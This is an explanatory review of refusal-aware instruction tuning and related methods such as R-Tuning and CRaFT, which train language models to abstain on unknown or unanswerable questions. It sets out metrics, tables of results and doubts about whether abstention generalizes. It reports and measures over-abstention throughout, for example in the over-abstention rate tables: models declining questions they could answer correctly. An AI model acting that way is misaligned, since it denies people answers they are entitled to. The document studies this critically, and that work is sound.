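# Refusal-aware instruction tuning and how well learned abstention generalizes

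## What does it mean for a language model to abstain, and what counts as a new domain?

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question because it does not know the answer or because nobody could determine one. It may say "I don't know", ask for a missing detail, or point out that the question rests on a mistake. Researchers want this behaviour because models otherwise tend to hallucinate, making plausible but false statements. Refusal-aware instruction tuning is one way to train it. Developers test a model on a set of questions, then train it to express ignorance on the ones it gets wrong. Researchers disagree about how far this behaviour generalizes beyond the training questions.

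Models also decline requests because an answer could do harm. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this safety refusal and distinguishes it from abstention, since a model can refuse a question it could answer correctly. Other work uses the terms more loosely. The "refusal" in "refusal-aware" means abstention, and the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) puts both behaviours under one heading.

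Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The instruction had no visible effect, although the three different dates suggest that the model did not know the answer.

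Newer models have more facts to draw on, but they still have gaps. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions from economically important fields, which they must answer from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this test on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 68%, so even the most accurate model abstains or answers incorrectly on nearly a third of the questions.

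### Why models answer everything

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that imitation leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then

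error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is small as well. If the date never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance, the misclassification rate approaches one half, and the error rate approaches one. A related bound concerns facts that appear only once: if that is true of 20% of the birthdays in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

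Even so, a model need not keep hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, although it imitates its training text badly. Later training could therefore teach abstention, which raises the question of why it so often teaches models to guess instead.

The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model pairs of prompts and good responses and adjust its weights to make those responses more probable. When the prompts are instructions and questions, this is called instruction tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) point out that this data gives an answer to every question, including questions about facts the model never learned in pretraining. On those questions, the model can only learn to produce an answer in the right form. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died,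 a model they had tuned in the ordinary way answered Lyon, but he died in Paris.

Preference training often follows. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the model learns this preference. Most benchmarks also favour guessing, because they don't penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* exceeded one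 half. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* does penalise wrong answers more than abstentions.

This account of instruction tuning is a little too simple for newer models. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly raised abstention on questions that called for it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Tülu's training data include requests that a model should turn down, but Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those requests have missing context. The effect of fine-tuning on abstention seems to depend on whether the training data include examples of abstention, and which kinds.

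### Unknown to one model, unanswerable for all

Kalai could answer the question about his birthday, and so could a model whose training text mentioned the date often enough. A question is known to a model if the model answers it correctly when tested, and unknown if it does not, so the label depends on both the model and the question. Zhang and colleagues report that, before any tuning, LLaMA-7B scored 26.8% and LLaMA-13B 41.4% on the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At least one question in seven therefore changes its label between the two models. The labels are also rough. Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so most of LLaMA-7B's correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

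An unanswerable question is one that no model could answer as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues sort such questions into six kinds and warn that the kinds overlap and leave some cases out. Zhang and colleagues also test questions about things that do not exist, which should have a separate row.

| Kind | Example | What prevents an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown to all | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has chosen the host yet |
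| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Invented entity | How long does a Leogoteo live in the wild? | There is no such animal |
| Missing context | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg per kg? | The dog's weight is missing |
| Unclear intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | "We" could be any team |
| Stale facts | What audience score does the newest season of a current series have? | The score may have changed since training |
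| Subjective matter | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | It depends on the criteria |

Stale facts differ from the other kinds because anyone with a web browser can look them up; the model lacks them only because its training text ends too early. The kinds also require different abilities. To abstain on the Leogoteo question, a model needs some sign that its memory holds nothing under that name. Memory doesn't help with the dog question, where the model has to work through the calculation and notice that a number is missing. A model can object to the Orwell question only if it knows who wrote the book. OLMo 7B Instruct, a small open model, replied that Orwell began writing it in 1938.

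### Fine-tuning and steering

Refusal-aware instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which some of the target responses express ignorance. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products are added to them. The choice of method can affect abstention. Wen and colleagues cite experiments by Brahman and others in which fully fine-tuned models declined too much and lost general abilities, while LoRA reduced both problems. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also teach abstention if its training pairs favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer on unknown questions, and a right answer over "I don't know" on known ones.

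Steering leaves all the weights alone. While a model processes a text, it holds a vector of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word), and researchers call this vector an activation. Lim and colleagues give the usual recipe for a steering vector. Run the model on a set of unanswerable questions and on a set of answerable ones, record the activation *h* at one layer at the last token of each prompt, and subtract the averages:

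*v* = mean of *h* over unanswerable prompts − mean of *h* over answerable prompts

Steering then scales *v* to length one and, as the model generates a reply, adds a multiple of it to the activation at that layer for every token, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* should push the model towards abstaining and a negative one towards answering. The vector captures any difference between the two sets of prompts, including accidental ones such as length or topic, so whether abstention carries over to new domains is as much a concern for steering as for fine-tuning.

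### The basic rates

A hypothetical test contains 100 questions that a model could answer correctly before any abstention training and 100 that it could not. Two different training methods then turn that model into model A and model B.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, known questions | 82 | 3 | 15 |
| Model A, unknown questions | 2 | 28 | 70 |
| Model B, known questions | 24 | 1 | 75 |
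| Model B, unknown questions | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The abstention rate is the share of unknown or unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, 70% for A and 90% for B. The over-abstention rate is the share of known or answerable questions on which it abstains, 15% for A and 75% for B. The hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that it answers wrongly, 28% for A and 10% for B. The abstention and hallucination rates alone favor B because neither counts over-abstention. Selectivity, which is the abstention rate minus the over-abstention rate, is 55 points for A and 15 for B. A model that abstains at random has a selectivity of about zero, however often it abstains. Blanket refusal, meaning an equal rise in abstention on both groups of questions, leaves selectivity unchanged.

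Published work uses these names inconsistently. In Wen and colleagues' survey, the "abstention rate" is the share of all questions on which a model abstains, and "abstention recall" is closer to the meaning above. *KGHaluBench* (2026) likewise counts hallucinations as a share of all questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.8% right on it, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. If every question a model failed to get right counts as unknown to it, the hallucination rates on unknown questions are about 49% and 96%. Llama's rate is lower because it abstained more often. These figures don't measure how often it abstained on questions it could have answered correctly.

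The same caution applies to the lowest hallucination rate on a leaderboard, because a model can reach it by declining nearly every question. In another snapshot of the rankings, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer using retrieved documents, reports results for Trust-Align 7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to abstain. Its abstention rate was 89.7%, up from 57.0% for the original model, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every model without this tuning attempted at least 78.7%. Selectivity therefore fell from at least 35.7 points to 32.4. The original model had correctly answered about half of the answerable questions that the tuned model declined.

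### Four shifts under one name

Papers describe a test as out-of-domain when it differs from the abstention training data, but the difference may be in the subject, the dataset, the prompt form or the kind of unanswerable question. A new subject is often the mildest change. Zhang and colleagues trained on questions from 15 of the 31 domains in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested on the other 16, so the source and style of the questions stayed the same. A new dataset changes the source and style, and usually the subjects too. The same team also trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, HaluEval. A new prompt form keeps the question but changes what surrounds it, for instance by altering the instructions or asking for a free reply instead of multiple choice. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention in both standard and reasoning models just by rewriting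 the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The kind of unanswerable question can also change, for example when a model trained to decline questions about obscure facts is tested on questions with false premises.

Models that have learned different lessons can score the same under one of these shifts and differently under another. One model might have learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about minor French architects. It would do well on a new dataset about architects and badly on chemistry. Another might have learned to respond to an internal sign that it has no answer stored. That should carry over to chemistry, but not to the questions about Orwell and Tom Sawyer, about whom the model has plenty stored, or to the one about the dog. A third might have learned to express doubt in response to a cue in the prompt. In the main version of R-Tuning, the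 model states its confidence after a fixed question about whether it is sure. That question appears in both training and testing, so success on HaluEval doesn't show what the model would do without it. Kirichenko and colleagues found wide gaps between datasets even without any special training. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models of that generation abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknowable answers, and almost never on medical questions stripped of the patient's details.

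Zhang and colleagues nonetheless drew a general conclusion from their tests. They called refusal a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task and grows stronger with training on several tasks at once. Their models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, all released in 2023 and weak by present standards. Wen and colleagues contrast this conclusion with a result from an appendix by Feng and others, who found that abstention tuning struggles to generalize across domains and models. They list abstention as a "meta-capability" among the topics for future research. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) still cites Feng's result as evidence of this difficulty, which suggests that there has been little progress. It also cites *AbstentionBench* to show that fine-tuning can erode abstention. The largest losses in *AbstentionBench*, though, came from training models to reason. Those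 losses concern how well abstention survives later training for other purposes, which is separate from whether it transfers to new questions.

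## How does R-Tuning teach a model to say it does not know?

R-Tuning first sorts the training questions into known and unknown ones, then fine-tunes the model to attach a statement of confidence to each answer. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their three models directly after pretraining.

### From a question to a training example

The model answers each training question once. For short factual questions like those in ParaRel, Zhang and colleagues count the model as right if the correct answer appears in the first few tokens of its output. For multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU, they take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Questions the model answers correctly go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set, so the sorting has to be repeated for each new model.

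R-Tuning then turns each question into a training text. The main version uses a template called padding, which gives the question, the correct answer, and the fixed follow-up "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text ends with "I am sure" for a known question and "I am unsure" for an unknown one. A variant, R-Tuning-R, uses a method called replacement, which drops the follow-up, keeps the answers to known questions, and replaces the answers to unknown questions with an expression of ignorance.

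Two questions from the paper's case studies show the difference, one about the headquarters of the airline Lion Air and the earlier one about the architect Hippolyte Le Bas. The first row gives hypothetical answers from the model before tuning.

| | Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Jakarta | Lyon |
| Correct answer | Jakarta | Paris |
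| Set | Certain | Uncertain |
| Target with padding | Jakarta, then "I am sure" | Paris, then "I am unsure" |
| Target with replacement | Jakarta | "It is not known" |

Zhang and colleagues preferred padding for two reasons. Replacement throws away correct answers that the model could learn from, and a model trained that way gives either an answer or an expression of ignorance, never both. The wording can also be wrong. Their sixteen expressions of ignorance came from earlier work on unanswerable questions, and several are false for a question that has an answer but is unknown to one model. For example, after replacement training, a model responded to the Le Bas question that it was impossible to know.

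With padding, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer in the training texts, because the template replaces the original model's wrong answer with the right one. The tuned model can therefore learn which questions the original model tended to get wrong, but it gets no practice in checking its own wrong answers.

### Training and reading out the confidence

Fine-tuning then minimises the usual cross-entropy loss,

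*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the *T* tokens of the answer and the confidence statement. The question's tokens count as context but not towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce questions. For Le Bas, each training step makes "Paris" more probable after the question and "unsure" more probable after the follow-up.

Making "Paris" more probable teaches the model a fact it didn't have, which can make it forget facts it did have. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes this happening when models were trained on a mixture of facts they always got right and facts they never got right. Training on the unknown facts caused the forgetting. Ordinary instruction tuning carries the same risk, and padding doesn't remove it. Replacement should avoid most of it, since it never trains the model on the missing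 answers.

At test time, the question goes into the same template and the model generates an answer. The evaluation code then adds the follow-up and the words "I am", and reads the probabilities the model gives to "sure" and "unsure" as the next word. The final confidence is a weighted combination of the probability of "sure" and the probability of the answer. In an invented example with equal weights, the model might give "Jakarta" a probability of 0.9 and "sure" 0.8, for a confidence of 0.85. For Le Bas, it might still answer "Lyon", with a probability of 0.3, and give "sure" 0.2, for a confidence of 0.25.

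So a padded model outputs "Lyon" with a warning rather than abstaining in the everyday sense. Someone has to decide how to handle the warning, and the simplest rule is to count "unsure" as an abstention and hide the answer.

### Sorting questions without an answer key

R-Tuning-U replaces the check against the correct answer with a measure of how much the model's answers vary. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets some randomness into its choice of words. The uncertainty is the entropy of the answers,

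*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *q*) ln *p*(*a*ⱼ | *q*)

where *p*(*a*ⱼ | *q*) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer *a*ⱼ to question *q*. If the model places Le Bas's death in Lyon five times, in Paris three times and in Marseille twice, then

*u* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give ln 10 (about 2.30). Zhang and colleagues rank the training questions by this entropy, *u*, label the most uncertain half "unsure" and the rest "sure", and train with the padding template as before. Sorting the questions this way doesn't require correct answers, but filling in the template still does.

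Labelling a fixed half of the training questions "sure" is crude. LLaMA-7B got only 38% of the in-domain ParaRel test questions right before tuning. If the training questions were about as hard, it got at least about a quarter of those labelled "sure" wrong. A question is also labelled "sure" if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because ten answers of "Lyon" have an entropy of 0. Entropy can also be too high, because it is calculated from strings rather than meanings, as Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. If a model states that Paris is the capital of France in two different wordings, five times each, the entropy is 0.69 even though the answer is always the same. This matters much more for full-sentence answers than for one-word answers.

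### What the AP score measures

Because padding yields a confidence for every answer, Zhang and colleagues evaluate it with average precision (AP), a score borrowed from object detection. Rank all the answers from most to least confident. The precision *P*(*k*) is the share of the top *k* answers that are right, and the recall *R*(*k*) is the share of all right answers that fall in the top *k*. Then

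AP = Σ [*R*(*k*) − *R*(*k* − 1)] × *P*(*k*)

Recall rises only at right answers, so AP is the average of the precision at each right answer. If four answers are ranked right, wrong, right, wrong, the precision is 1 at the first right answer and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.83. AP would be 1 if both right answers were at the top and 0.42 if both were at the bottom.

Average precision (AP) has a serious weakness for this purpose because it mixes a model's accuracy with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A training method can raise AP by improving either. A random ranking has an AP close to the share of positives, as *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* notes for classifiers in general. Here the positives are the right answers, so a model that gets 90% of questions right scores about 90 even if its confidence is random. The area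 under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 whatever the accuracy.

### Results on the training subjects

The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with training and test questions drawn from the same subjects. Accuracy is the share of all test questions that the ordinarily tuned model got right, which is roughly what its AP would be if its confidence were random.

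| Dataset and model | Accuracy, ordinary tuning (%) | AP, ordinary tuning | AP, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 60.58 | 92.89 | 93.23 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 63.72 | 93.32 | 93.64 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 66.53 | 94.00 | 94.44 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 21.12 | 24.19 | 24.96 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 33.25 | 58.16 | 59.05 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 42.97 | 51.93 | 68.87 |

On ParaRel, R-Tuning scored less than half a point above ordinary tuning at every model size. Ordinary tuning's score was already about 30 points above its accuracy, so the probability a model assigns to its own answer must separate right from wrong quite well without special training. R-Tuning also ranks answers using both the probability of the answer and the probability of "sure", while ordinary tuning uses only the probability of the answer.

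The 17-point gain on MMLU at 13B is due in large part to a weak baseline. From LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B, ordinary tuning's accuracy rose by nearly 10 points, but its AP fell by 6. If its AP had stayed as far above its accuracy as it was at 7B, R-Tuning's lead would have been about one point. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets, ordinary tuning led on MMLU by 74.95 to 73.81 at 13B and by 63.88 to 54.19 at 7B. But R-Tuning led by 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA, where models answer questions from supplied documents. Across the five datasets and three models, ordinary tuning was ahead in six of fifteen comparisons.

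A model tuned with the replacement variant either answers or abstains, so its decisions can be examined more directly. Zhang and colleagues report how many questions each tuned model answered, and the original model's accuracy on those questions and on the whole test. The rates below are calculated from these figures. A question counts as known here if the original model answered it correctly.

| Dataset and model | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Selectivity (points) |
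|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 80 | 16 | 65 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 84 | 17 | 67 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 94 | 95 | −1 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 92 | 85 | 7 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 68 | 43 | 25 |

The method clearly worked on ParaRel. On MMLU, the two smaller models abstained on nearly every question, and OpenLLaMA-3B was no better than chance at choosing which ones to answer. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. If the original models guessed at random whenever they lacked the answer, nearly half of LLaMA-13B's correct answers and about nine tenths of LLaMA-7B's were lucky. No pattern in the questions can predict which guesses were correct, so labels based on those guesses gave the models little to learn from.

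R-Tuning also improves newer models on ParaRel, but by very different amounts. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ParaRel and scored their reliability out of 100, combining correct answers to known questions with abstention on unknown ones. R-Tuning raised Llama's score to 79.0, from 69.3 when the model only saw examples of stated confidence in its prompt. Qwen's score rose only from 80.2 to 82.7. R-Tuning-U scored lower than R-Tuning on both models, with 75.2 for Llama and 70.1 for Qwen, although it had been slightly ahead on ParaRel at all three model sizes in the 2023 tests.

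### Does learned uncertainty beat sampling at test time?

Zhang and colleagues also found that R-Tuning-U had a higher AP, on both datasets and at every model size, than an ordinarily tuned model that measured its confidence by sampling. The ordinary model answered each test question ten times, gave the most common answer, and took the share of samples that agreed with it as its confidence. On ParaRel, R-Tuning-U scored between 93.3 and 95.4, against 87.9 to 89.4 for sampling. On MMLU, it scored 64.7 against 48.3 at 7B and 66.0 against 58.7 at 13B. The result is surprising, as Zhang and colleagues themselves noted, because sampling measures uncertainty directly, while R-Tuning-U only predicts it from what it saw in training. They suggest that learning to predict uncertainty builds information about confidence into the model's activations, which then helps it answer easier questions.

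The paper's own figures suggest simpler explanations for R-Tuning-U's lead in AP. Agreement among ten samples can take only ten values, so it ranks answers coarsely, with many ties. On ParaRel it did worse than the same ordinarily tuned model's answer probability from a single pass, which reached 92.9 to 94.0. Against that baseline, R-Tuning-U's lead shrinks to 0.4–1.4 points. R-Tuning-U also answered more questions correctly in most cases (70.5% against 65.8% on ParaRel at 13B), which raises AP whether or not the model is better at judging which of its answers are right.

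To test the learned statement separately, Zhang and colleagues ranked the sampling method's answers by R-Tuning-U's probability of "sure". On ParaRel this gave an AP of 73 to 80, well below the result from ranking by simple agreement. The AP was still above the accuracy of 60% to 66%, so the learned "sure" evidently carries some information. But most of R-Tuning-U's high score seems to come from the probability of its answers.

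The evidence for R-Tuning-U is stronger on calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. On ParaRel, it fell from 0.23–0.26 with sampling to 0.02–0.06 with R-Tuning-U. However, a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, for example if it always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence.

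A different team later ran a stricter comparison on newer models and got the opposite result. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning with padding to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately for each of three sets of factual questions. They counted "unsure" as an abstention and recorded how many questions each tuned model answered. They then had the untuned model answer the same number of questions, selecting those on which it was most confident. They measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is computed from ten samples, like the entropy above, but groups answers by meaning.

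R-Tuned Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 60% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and got 18.9% of those wrong. The original model got 8.6% wrong on the 60% of questions where its semantic entropy, measured by sampling, was lowest. Sampling had the lower error rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, averaging 23.6% against 29.0% for R-Tuning. The comparison does not exactly repeat the 2023 experiment, since it tests R-Tuning rather than R-Tuning-U, and fine-tuning may have worsened the answers as well as the choice of when to abstain. Still, the results make it hard to believe that training on uncertainty generally works better than measuring it.

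R-Tuning still has the advantage of needing no extra samples at test time. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses the original model's activations to predict whether that model's answer is right. The probe needs no extra samples either, and its average error rate was 24.8%.

### Weak points in the labels

Most of R-Tuning's problems come from using a single answer to decide whether a question counts as known. If a model gets a question right in four samples out of ten, a single sampled answer will put it in the certain set 40% of the time. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes a finer scheme that samples many answers, varying the examples in the prompt, and sorts facts into four grades, from those the model always gets right to those it never gets right. R-Tuning puts some facts from the two middle grades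 in the certain set and others in the uncertain set.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, list lucky guesses and formatting failures as further sources of wrong labels. To measure how much stricter labels help, they compared plain R-Tuning on Qwen3-8B with a version that kept only training questions on which ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The stricter version raised the reliability score from 75.0 to 76.2 on TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and from 58.7 to 60.0 on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries. These gains are small, so the noise from labeling each question by a single sampled answer can't be the main limit on R-Tuning, at least for this model.

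Even clean labels would leave some doubt about what a model learns from them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the training questions several times each. In most cases, its answers varied more on questions the smaller models had got wrong. On ParaRel, for instance, the average entropy of its answers was 0.74 for questions unknown to LLaMA-13B and 0.44 for known ones. The uncertain set therefore contains questions that are hard for models in general. A model could do well in training by learning to recognize hard questions, without using any signal of what it doesn't know itself.

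The labels also have only two values, "sure" and "unsure", and Zhang and colleagues concede that a stated degree of confidence would be more accurate. The probability of "sure" does vary continuously, and the AP score uses it, but in the training texts a question the model nearly answered correctly gets the same label as one it got completely wrong.

Finally, the labels become outdated during training, because they describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, with no expressions of ignorance in the data. Among the MMLU questions where the model had originally given the correct option a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. Some of the rises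 may have been too small to change the answer, but a model that improves on an "unknown" question while training on its old label is learning to abstain on something it may now know. Padding should make this worse, because the same training text that labels the Le Bas question "unsure" also teaches the model that he died in Paris.

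## What do the methods that followed R-Tuning change?

Like R-Tuning, later methods test a model on questions, label the questions and fine-tune the model on them. They change how the questions are labelled, which labelled questions go into training, or what output the training favours. Most replace the answer to an unknown question with "I don't know" rather than using padding.

### Labels from repeated sampling

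The simplest fix is to ask the model each question more than once. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama-2 chat models and computed the expected accuracy for each question, meaning the share of answers that were correct. They then compared three ways of turning that share into training text.

- The "absolute" method compares 0.9 with a threshold. If the question passes, the target is one of the model's own right answers, and otherwise it is an apology for not being able to answer.
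- The "confidence" method sorts questions in the same way, but puts a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" before the answers to known questions.
- The "multisample" method turns the question into ten training examples, nine with the right answers and one with the apology, so the training data preserve the odds.

All three use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues score the result by averaging a "prudence" score with one minus the over-abstention rate. Prudence is the abstention rate, except that it leaves out questions the tuned model has started to answer correctly. The combined honesty score is therefore close to (1 + selectivity)/2, and a model that never abstains gets 0.5. They report that this score rose markedly after fine-tuning and that prompting alone was not enough.

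In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted a question as known to Llama-2-7b-chat only if all ten sampled answers were right, the strictest possible threshold. This made 55% of their TriviaQA test questions unknown. They trained the model to respond to unknown questions with a fixed statement that it didn't know the answer, and to known questions with one of its own right answers, so the training added no new facts.

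After supervised fine-tuning on these targets, the model abstained on 84% of the unknown questions, compared with 54% when it was only prompted to say "I don't know" where appropriate. But it also abstained on 43% of the known questions, so its selectivity was 41 points. A lower threshold labels fewer questions unknown, and the tuned model then abstains less.

The same team tested whether the labels must come from the model being trained. They fine-tuned Llama on labels from two other models of about the same size.

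| Source of the labels | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 84 | 43 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92 | 61 | 31 |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 97 | 81 | 16 |

If abstention training taught a model only which questions are hard for models in general, another model's labels should work almost as well as its own. The drop in selectivity is some evidence that Llama learned more than that from its own labels. This evidence is confounded, because the Mistral and Baichuan sets also contained more unknown questions, which alone makes a model abstain more.

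### Conflicting and outdated labels

Repeated sampling gives a steadier estimate of correctness, but Zhu and colleagues argue against relying on correctness alone. Their method, CRaFT, is designed to reduce over-abstention by removing two kinds of conflict from the training data.

A static conflict arises when two questions produce nearly the same activation but get opposite targets because the model answered only one of them correctly. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues match each unknown question with the known question whose last-layer activation is most similar. The conflict rate is the share of unknown questions for which that similarity exceeds a cut-off such as 0.97, where 1 means that the two activations point in exactly the same direction. Training on such pairs pushes the model both to answer and to abstain in almost the same internal state, so it can end up declining known questions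 that are close to unknown ones.

A dynamic conflict occurs when fine-tuning improves the model's answer to a question whose target is still "I don't know". This is the problem of outdated labels described earlier.

CRaFT deals with static conflicts by measuring certainty as well as correctness. For a multiple-choice question, correctness *μ* is the probability of the right option, and certainty *c* is the negative of the entropy used in R-Tuning-U, computed from the option probabilities. Certainty is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and −1.39 if it spreads it evenly over four. For open questions, *μ* is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, and *c* is the average similarity in meaning between those answers. Zhu and colleagues argue that a tiny change in the activation can flip an answer from right to wrong, while certainty changes smoothly, so groups that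 differ in certainty should also differ in their activations.

CRaFT handles dynamic conflicts with a rehearsal run. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and with high certainty, then measures *μ* again on all the training questions. The change in *μ*, written Δ*μ*, shows which questions the model would get better at during fine-tuning anyway.

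CRaFT first classifies questions with *μ* at or above a threshold as known candidates and those below it with a negative Δ*μ* as unknown candidates, and discards the rest. It then keeps the most certain known candidates and the least certain unknown ones.

Here is how it would treat four multiple-choice questions with a threshold of 0.5 and room for one known and one unknown question. The probabilities are invented.

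| Question | *μ* before rehearsal | *μ* after | Certainty *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | 0.94 | 0.95 | −0.29 | Train on "Jakarta" |
| Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? | 0.22 | 0.18 | −1.38 | Train on "I don't know" |
| Which element has the symbol W? | 0.35 | 0.52 | −1.25 | Discard in step 1 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.36 | Discard in step 2 |

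On the Le Bas question, the model gives Lyon a probability of 0.30, Marseille 0.26, and Paris and Bordeaux 0.22 each, which is close to guessing. CRaFT drops the tungsten question because the model is already moving toward the right answer. On the last question, the model gives Sydney 0.92. That question passes the first step, but CRaFT chooses the Le Bas question over it in the second because the model is so sure of its wrong answer. R-Tuning would have labelled all three questions unknown. CRaFT's version of the data has fewer contradictions, but it also gives the model little practice at abstaining where it is confidently wrong.

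The algorithm as printed discards any open question that the model gets wrong ten times out of ten, because *μ* is already zero and cannot fall. The caption of the paper's diagram gives a different rule, which excludes only questions with a positive Δ*μ* and so would keep these.

Zhu and colleagues tested CRaFT on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on either MMLU or TriviaQA. They report the shares of all test questions that a model gets right and wrong, and combine them in a Truthful Helpfulness Score, which simplifies to

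THS = right after − wrong after × (right before / wrong before)

A model that abstains at random scores 0. On MMLU, Llama-3 initially answered 66.8% of questions correctly and 33.1% incorrectly. After training with labels based on correctness alone, it answered 63.9% correctly and 21.6% incorrectly, for a score of 20.4. After CRaFT, it answered 53.3% correctly and 9.6% incorrectly, for a score of 34.0.

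CRaFT makes a better trade-off overall, but it is hard to say that it fixes over-abstention. It gave fewer right answers than training on correctness-only labels did in all four in-domain tests, and it scored higher because it removed more wrong ones. Its two changes, using certainty and adding a rehearsal run, don't reliably help on their own. On TriviaQA with Llama-3, using certainty without the rehearsal run lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8, while using both gave 21.5.

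### Cleaning labels with a probe

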